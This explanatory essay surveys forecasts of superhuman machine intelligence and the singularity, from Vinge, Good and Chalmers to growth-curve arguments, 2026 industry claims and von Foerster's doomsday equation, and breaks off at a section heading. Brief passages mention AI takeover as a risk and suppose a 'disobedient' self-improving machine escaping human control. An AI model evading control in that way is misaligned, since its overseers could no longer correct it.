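# Forecasts of Superhuman Machine Intelligence and the Singularity in Foresight Work

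## What is being forecast, and who does the forecasting

Forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence are predictions that people will build machines able to outthink them at almost everything, and that human affairs will change radically once such machines exist. Scientists and writers have made these forecasts since the mid-twentieth century, often with dates attached. A well-known example appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993) wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and added that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

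Vinge's paper makes two claims. The first is a forecast of when superhuman intelligence will arrive. AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone can check this forecast when the time comes, provided people agree on what counts as superhuman intelligence. The second claim is that people living before the event cannot work out what comes after it. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point where existing models "must be discarded". No date can settle this claim, and the more literally one takes it, the less one can predict beyond the event. Vinge did not take it entirely literally, since later in the paper he guesses that the minds that might follow could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

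### Superhuman intelligence, AGI and the intelligence explosion

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every field of thought. Vinge separated a weak form, a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. This matters for forecasting because faster computers could plausibly produce the weak form, but a trend in computer speed can't be used to predict when the strong form will arrive. Vinge also allowed for routes other than AI, including computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He observed, though, that people who speak of superhuman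 minds are usually thinking of an AI project.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and they admit they have no very precise definition in mind. Few people do, so two forecasters with identical expectations about the technology can name dates decades apart if one requires AI to do competent office work and the other requires it to do every paid occupation. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived. Whether he was right depends largely on how AGI is defined.

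In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good conjectured that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvements, or an intelligence explosion. AI researchers now call the underlying loop recursive self-improvement. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classified explosions by what the machines must improve. An explosion might need only better software, but it might also need better chip designs, with or without more automated chip production. The delays between improvements differ because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

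### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as before. The sentence is Ulam's summary, published a year after his friend's death, and it does not show which of them chose the word. It also does not mention thinking machines. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, credits von Neumann with forecasting the singularity's arrival, which is more than one remembered conversation can support. Vinge read the passage more cautiously and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

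Half a century later, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Some nearly contradict each other. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for instance, defines the singularity as the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Another meaning, infinite progress in a finite time, has almost no defenders. Most uses, however, fall into three groups.

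*Runaway self-improvement* is Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared its strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. In that version, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes in *steadily accelerating change*, the view that the pace of change rises over history because technology helps to make better technology. In the strong version of this view, progress follows curves smooth enough for a forecaster to predict when a given technology will arrive.

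Vinge's talk of discarded models amounts to a claim that prediction has a limit. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played as well as it did. The example also exposes a weakness in the strong version of the claim, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move by a much stronger player can still predict who will win.

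Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future stays predictable and that the new minds do not speed up chip-making. Both assumptions contradict the strong versions of the other ideas.

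People do in fact accept one idea and reject another. Ulam's remark describes acceleration without any superhuman machine. Sandberg sketches the reverse case, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. Nothing accelerates, yet the line eventually crosses the human level, and the crossing surprises people because they are poor at noticing differences among machines much less capable than themselves. The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden describes his position, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no break in history, since on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than earlier increases in complexity. Huang, who says that AGI is already here, has also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

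Eden concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the mid-twenty-first century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That may well describe what singularity writers believe, but it doesn't make evidence for one component evidence for the others. Sandberg says that long historical series can bear on accelerating change but can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. For example, even a steep rise in world output over ten thousand years is not evidence about whether a machine can redesign itself.

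### Three growth curves

Much of the argument about acceleration depends on whether growth is exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped (logistic). A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year. The percentage rises as the quantity gets larger if growth is hyperbolic, and falls as the quantity nears a ceiling if growth is S-shaped. The table shows three imaginary quantities that start at 100 and grow at first by 1 per cent a year, with a ceiling of 1,000 for the S-shaped one.

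| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 300 | 2,009 | no value | 757 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 69 years forever. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12½, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 100, and the formula has no value after that. The S-shaped quantity stays close to the exponential one for half a century. Its yearly gains grow until about year 198, when it reaches half its ceiling, and then shrink.

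The three curves look alike early on because they differ only in how the growth rate changes with size, which has little effect until the size has changed a lot. At year 20 the three quantities are within 3 per cent of each other. Estimates of ancient population or output are much rougher than that, so an observer at that point could not choose a curve from the data alone and would need a theory of what drives the growth and what might stop it.

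Sandberg gives the standard equation for the growth of knowledge X as X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, adds a ceiling K, which could stand for a finite stock of discoverable facts. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can measure precisely can therefore produce very different forecasts.

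Sandberg treats the infinity as a sign that the formula has left the range in which it applies, much as singularities in the theory of gravity mark the limits of that theory. For example, several researchers found that world population fitted a hyperbola well, but it has departed from the curve since 1970. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) similarly accepts that physical limits may keep runaway machine intelligence from being a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, though he finds the name close enough.

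### Who makes the forecasts

Five kinds of forecaster have dealt with these claims, and they produce different things.

Futures studies is the academic and professional study of possible, probable and preferred futures. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* traces it to H. G. Wells, who called for a systematic study of the future in 1902, and to the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank that became independent in 1948. Several RAND staff left to found organizations such as the Institute for the Future. Early practitioners hoped for mathematical tools that would predict accurately. That hope faded after frequent failures, and responsible futurists now mostly explore alternative futures. A futurist trained in this approach may consider "When will superhuman AI arrive?" a badly framed question.

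Government foresight units do similar work, scanning for developments that policymakers should prepare for. In an early American precedent, President Hoover appointed a committee in 1930 to report on social trends as a basis for national policy.

Survey researchers ask experts for dates or probabilities and publish the spread of answers. RAND developed one method, the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see the group's replies and reconsider. This reduces the influence of rank and force of personality. Both ordinary and Delphi surveys measure opinion, so their value as forecasts depends on whether the experts know anything about the subject.

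Forecasting tournaments check forecasters' accuracy by scoring their probabilities against what happens. The organisers set resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether an event happened. Participants with unusually accurate records are called superforecasters. This check works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but scores for an event decades away come too late to help anyone choose whom to believe.

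Finally, some forecasts come from independent groups that focus on AI and its consequences, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Forethought, and the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked. These groups have given superhuman AI more sustained attention than most. They may also attract people who already expect it, and Sandberg warns that people inclined to believe in a particular singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. Technical knowledge only partly protects against this bias. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society rests largely on assumptions about history and technological change, and that AI engineers have no special authority on those subjects.

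### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely an event is, usually by a given date. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes scenarios as plausible alternative stories and says they are not predictions. Planners often write four at a time. They pick two important uncertainties, give each two outcomes, and write a story for every combination. They do this to find plans that would work reasonably well in all four.

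Readers often confuse scenarios with forecasts. A ministry that includes superhuman AI in one scenario out of four has not assigned it a probability of 25 per cent, or any probability, and leaving it out would not mean the ministry thought it impossible. A story with names, dates and a chain of events feels more convincing than a bare statement, but each added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. A scenario can be scored for accuracy only if its writer attaches dates and probabilities to particular events in it.

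### A short chronology

- 1904–09: The American historian Henry Adams extrapolates from the growth of coal extraction to human thought and, in Fisher and Severini's account, expects near-vertical progress by 2025 at the latest.
- 1958: Ulam publishes the remark about an "essential singularity".
- 1965: Good describes the intelligence explosion and thinks an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the century ends.
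- 1983: Vinge introduces the term "singularity" for this transition, as Chalmers notes, in an opinion article for the magazine *Omni*.
- 1993: Vinge gives his window of 2005 to 2030.
- 1999–2005: Kurzweil popularises accelerating change in two books, and arrives at about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the singularity.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* examines how a superintelligent machine might emerge, behave and threaten humanity.
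- 2025–26: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in June 2025 that the "takeoff" has started, and within sixteen months he and other industry leaders declare that the singularity has arrived.

The 2026 declarations differ from everything above them in the list because they announce the singularity rather than predict it. They also use the word in different senses. Altman, in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, describes an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is closest to the accelerating change sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he meant a loop in which AI speeds up the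 research that produces better AI. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

According to The Week, the scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives making these claims had defined their terms. In the same article, Bostrom said that people might cross into a singularity without noticing, just as a person falling into a black hole passes the point of no return while everything still looks the same. Shivam points out that recursive self-improvement is easier to test, since a system is either improving its own successor without human direction or it is not. Altman's June 2025 essay claimed only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

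## The argument from self-improving machines

Most forecasts of a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence depend on an argument that Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
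3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from the first two. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good left implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The four steps don't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to design.

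Good's definition is also stricter than the conclusion requires. A machine that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same process, which is why recent versions of the argument focus on automating AI research.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition affects whether people benefit from the explosion but not whether it happens, since a disobedient machine could improve itself just as quickly. Good nonetheless wanted people to build the machine early, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depended on it.

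The anonymous prediction tracker SuperintelligenceRecord quotes in full Good's estimate that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. That estimate does not follow from the argument either. He thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and most of his paper is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

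### Vinge's forecast

Vinge turned Good's conjecture into a dated forecast. In a 1983 article for *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. His 1993 NASA paper added reasons to expect that the change would come soon, happen quickly and be very hard to stop.

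Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change on living bodies. People can imagine a course of action and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to outpace people in the same way. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* reproduces his claim that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid".

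Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 for superhuman intelligence on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. Of his four routes to it, all but the biological one depend largely on better computers. The hardware trend is separate from the feedback loop, so a forecaster could be right about the loop and wrong about the date, or the reverse.

Vinge also thought that progress toward the transition would continue even if all governments understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. This is a political claim and needs its own evidence.

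### When improvement runs away

Suppose each generation of machines is twice as able as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to produce. If each later generation takes half as long as the last, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If each generation instead takes 1.5 times as long as the last, ability keeps rising but does not grow without limit in a finite time. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each level of ability.

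| Generations completed | Ability (start = 1) | Each takes half as long | Each takes 12 months | Each takes 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 36 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.3 | 60 | 158 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 120 | 1,360 |

In the last column, the tenth doubling alone takes 38 years. Good's four steps are true in all three cases, since machines design better machines in each, but only one case is an explosion.

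The columns differ in how quickly research gets harder, assuming that a machine with twice the ability does twice as much research in a month. The intervals halve only if each doubling of ability takes no more work than the one before. If each doubling takes twice as much work, the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel out, and every generation takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much work, each generation takes longer than the one before, as in the last column.

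Researchers express this as the returns to research effort, or r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. The central question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is whether r is above or below one. In the example, r is exactly one in the 12-month column and about 0.6 in the last column.

Ord adds that ability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks towards zero. Larger improvements cannot make up for a fixed delay. If each generation took a year and multiplied ability by 2, then 4, then 16, growth would outrun any exponential, but ability would still be finite on every date. Ord shows that the usual equation for self-improvement, which has the same form as Sandberg's equation for knowledge, leaves out this kind of growth because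 it allows nothing between exponential growth and infinite ability at a finite date.

Real delays probably have a minimum. If each new generation takes at least three months to produce, the fast column runs 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, and from that point ability doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. This growth would be exponential, though extraordinarily fast compared with any other technology. Like Sandberg, Ord does not take the infinity literally, but he argues that the formula could still be useful because even if it fits only briefly, it might cover an enormous range of capability in that time.

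### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument so that philosophers could examine it premise by premise. He used AI to mean machines of at least human level, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
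2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a person could accept the argument and still reject Vinge's dates. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

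The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they would probably use an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when they improve it. Learning algorithms may well be extendible. Copying a human brain into a computer might not be, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. The third premise requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had left out this assumption about returns, and Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the ways it could fail.

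Chalmers thought the main obstacles were more likely to be a lack of motivation than a lack of capacity. People might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might not want to build successors. If Vinge is right that competition makes restraint impossible, it removes the obstacle Chalmers took most seriously.

### Speed and intelligence

The worked example used "ability" loosely. Chalmers separated an explosion of speed, in which machines think faster and faster, from an explosion of intelligence, in which they think better. Either could happen without the other, though he noted that they would work well together.

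The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the distinction in a 2012 response to Chalmers. He imagined minds living in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. The inhabitants notice no change if their surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts. Outside observers see an explosion of activity that they soon can no longer follow. Hutter concluded that faster computation alone need not amount to an explosion of intelligence, at least from the inside.

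Similar doubts appear in the replies to Vinge that the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998 from about a dozen scientists, philosophers and writers. Alexander Chislenko imagined that engineers could already model the intelligence of a small insect and that computers would become a million times faster over the next forty years. He wrote that without better designs, the result would be a lot of very fast insects. Max More argued that many cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not built anything smarter than themselves, so he saw no reason why the first human-level machines should do so at once.

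More's argument is weaker than Chislenko's. Unlike scientists, a machine might copy itself by the thousand, edit its own mind and run a controlled experiment on a changed version of itself overnight. More's stronger point was that very fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments, money and the cooperation of slower people. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

### Diminishing returns, limits and the measure of intelligence

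Hanson himself replied that returns diminish, because the easy improvements tend to come first. People who expect an explosion, he wrote, often picture an engineer who repeatedly becomes 1 per cent smarter and finds each step equally hard. He noted that computers had made engineers effectively much cleverer for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder at the same time.

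Two later critics made the objection more precise. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), pointed out that a machine could improve itself forever without reaching twice its original intelligence. This would happen if the first improvement added half the original intelligence and each later one were half the size of the one before. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that the claim that acceleration would be sustained is extraordinary and that its defenders have offered too little evidence for it. He relied partly on economists' findings that new ideas require more and more research effort.

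The usual answer is that rising difficulty alone does not rule out acceleration. An r of 1.5 already accounts for research becoming harder with every doubling, and progress still accelerates because the machines' contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Hanson's example also comes from a period when computers helped with part of the design work and people did the rest. People were a fixed input that limited progress, and full automation would remove that limit. Good overlooked the possibility of Walsh's series, but a series that shrinks much more slowly is also possible, and the arithmetic cannot show which one describes AI research. The diminishing-returns objection is therefore a reason to reject Good's "unquestionably", but how quickly returns to AI research diminish still has to be measured.

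Walsh and Thorstad also argued that physics limits how fast and how densely a machine can compute, and that some problems require so much more work as they get larger that extra speed hardly helps. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer ten times as fast can handle only about three more items in the same time. Chalmers accepted that intelligence might have a ceiling but saw little reason to put it close to the human level, which evolution reached under constraints such as the size of the skull. Designers can also often use good approximations when an exact solution would take too long to compute. These limits would rule out superhuman intelligence only if they lay just above the level of the cleverest people, and nobody has shown that they do.

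Measurement is a more awkward problem for both sides, because "accelerating intelligence" has no definite meaning without a scale, and no agreed scale exists. Thorstad cited evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess and Go, among other tasks. But in chess ratings, every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and progress in the same games can look slow or explosive depending on whether one plots ratings or odds.

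Chalmers tried to avoid the problem by setting aside intelligence in general. His argument needs only some capacity that helps to increase itself, and other important abilities that increase with it. Recent models avoid the problem in a similar way, by measuring the computational efficiency of AI systems. Ord warns that this measures something different, since greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI workers without making any of them cleverer. He calls the result a labour explosion, and treats it as a rough lower bound on what could happen if the machines also worked on their own intelligence. The step from more AI workers to more intelligent ones remains the least developed part of the argument.

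### Forecasting an event that ends forecasting

Vinge's forecast is compatible with his claim that people must discard their old models, as long as the forecast stops at the event. Trends in hardware or research automation may show when machines will cross a threshold, even if those trends do not continue afterwards.

Taken literally, the claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable rules out forecasts that run past the threshold. Someone who accepts it cannot give a probability that superhuman AI will turn out well, or estimate the world's population fifty years after it arrives. Bostrom, who also contributed to Hanson's collection, noticed that if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, rather than just very little, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because no action taken now would have foreseeable results. He regretted that some writers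 had made unpredictability part of the definition.

The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could give Clinton a high probability of winning. To predict something about a world with superhuman machines, a forecaster only has to find some outcomes more likely than others. Nielsen first pointed out that even a superhuman machine very probably cannot send signals faster than light, and that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states.

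Vinge had compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they have no abstract ideas at all, whereas people have them and can grasp a good deal about minds unlike their own, especially if someone explains. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it ordinarily does, while Vinge had described a point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

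Forecasts that only rule out what physics forbids are the safest of these forecasts but the least helpful, because limits such as the speed of light don't help predict wages or wars. Bostrom suggested more informative forecasts. He thought the values of the people who build the first superintelligence would probably shape what follows, unless they made a serious mistake when setting the machine's goals. He also thought economic reasoning might predict some of the behaviour of several independent machines if they competed.

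Recent writers make more detailed conditional forecasts. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that also required large-scale industrial production would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list the problems that would follow, including AI takeover, new weapons and the governance of space, with a separate heading for unknown unknowns. Such forecasts deserve less confidence than the exclusions because they depend on assumptions about motives and institutions that superhuman machines might overturn. They are still specific enough for people to dispute and act on, which would be impossible if the wall were opaque.

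### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026 a University of Cambridge programme published a new version of Good's argument, written by more than 20 researchers. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

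In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, where the delays between improvements are shortest.

AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at roughly today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If AI did all the research, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold over months or years.

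They base the returns to research on historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In the terms of the worked example, each doubling would take roughly 70 to 90 per cent as long as the one before. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

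Much could get in the way. Chan and colleagues discuss several possible brakes and are frank about how little anyone knows.

| Possible brake | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models stylised |
| Computing power | Mixed; an explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must |
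| Data | Varies by field; AI research gives quick feedback, while biology often has to wait for real-world results |
| Tasks that resist automation | Only indirect evidence that fast enough automation elsewhere could outweigh them |
| Slow processes | No direct evidence; training runs can take three months or more, and the known ways round this may not go far |

They make a much weaker claim than Good's, concluding that a coherent path to an explosion is consistent with the evidence. Gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They also allow that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

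Whether today's systems have begun the process is a matter of interpretation. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two views. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop. Others think AI coding tools are like spreadsheets or modern programming languages, useful aids that leave people in charge. Hanson's remark about engineers supports the second group. Chan and colleagues reply that earlier tools sped up only part of the work, whereas AI is replacing people across a growing share of it, so each software improvement speeds up more of the work on the next one.

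Their estimate of the returns is more vulnerable. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with AI doing all the research. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* questions the value of a workforce of millions. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents working in parallel finish many tasks sooner but add little on the hardest problems, and the gains can level off quickly. Naam admits that the experiments are few and that his extrapolation to a billion agents may not hold, so both sides are extrapolating far beyond limited data. If he is right about parallel work, however, the figure of millions of researchers greatly overstates the effective workforce.

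For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The staff may know more, or people who expect an explosion may be more inclined to work at those companies.

Better estimates of r would require figures that only the companies have, such as how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these figures. Seventeen of Field's interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make outside checks harder. In November 2026 the research organisation METR reported that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones'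 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

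## The argument from accelerating history

Some forecasters take a long historical record of population, energy, output or inventions, observe that the pace of change has risen, and calculate when the trend would become vertical. This argument is separate from that of Good and Vinge, who reasoned from how machines might improve themselves.

The forecaster has to choose a measure, a curve, and the point on the curve that counts as the event. If the curve is a hyperbola, that point is the date at which it goes to infinity. An exponential has no such date, so the forecaster has to pick a threshold.

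### Henry Adams's coal curve

Henry Adams made an early forecast of this kind. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured social progress by the power the world drew from coal. He estimated that this power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because people were getting three to four times more power out of each ton by the end of that period. As a rough check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835. The result was 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

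Adams had no statistics from before 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and wrote that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He then extended the law from coal to human thought, although he had no way of measuring thought. He expected that, at the rate of progress in his own time, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

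Steady doubling cannot produce a final date, however. Adams got one from a different rule, in a 1909 essay that his brother published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Chemists had shown that substances change abruptly from solid to liquid to gas, and Adams supposed that thought passes through similar phases. The length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before:

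- The Religious Phase lasts 90,000 years.
- The Mechanical Phase lasts 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The Electric Phase lasts about 17½ years, until 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase lasts about four years and brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Fisher and Severini's date of 2025 comes from a variant of Adams's calculation in which the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000. The next two phases would then take 20 years and about 4½ years. Adams thought the extra century made a negligible difference.

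His rule has a basic flaw because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. Counted in months, the Electric Phase would last five years and end in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Adams himself had called the formula of squares merely convenient in 1904 and said that any other would do as well. In 1909 he left it to physicists to find the right one.

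Coal output did not double every ten years after 1900 either. At that rate, the world would have mined about 4,000 times as much in 2020 as in 1900. It mined roughly ten times as much, and better engines and power stations make up only a small part of the difference. Adams was also unsure what would follow the last phase. He suggested that people might gain control of cosmic forces or that thought might settle into a long stationary period, neither of which involved a thinking machine.

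### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used better data than Adams and gave a reason for the acceleration. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He and his colleagues began with the usual finding in biology that crowding slows a population's growth. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for instance, follows an S-curve. They suggested that humans might be different because humans communicate. A population that cooperates can act like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play that game better.

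If so, the growth rate rises with the number of people. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. When k is 1, twice as many people grow twice as fast. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from another. The best-fitting curve was:

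N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the calculated population goes to infinity.

*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

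Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years and pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is true of calendar time, but on their curve the population doubles infinitely many times in those last 69 years. The curve also fails when extended backwards in time, since it dates the first human being to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as they noted.

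The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | about 1.5% |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 | 14% | under 1% |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 | 25% | under 1% |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

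The actual populations for 1960 and 1970 come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*, and the 2026 figure comes from Statistics Times. Scientific American's *The World Population Just Hit 8 Billion* gives 15 November 2022 as the United Nations' date for reaching 8 billion. Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed, and the population is about one twenty-fifth of the formula's value for the start of that year.

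### Why population left the curve

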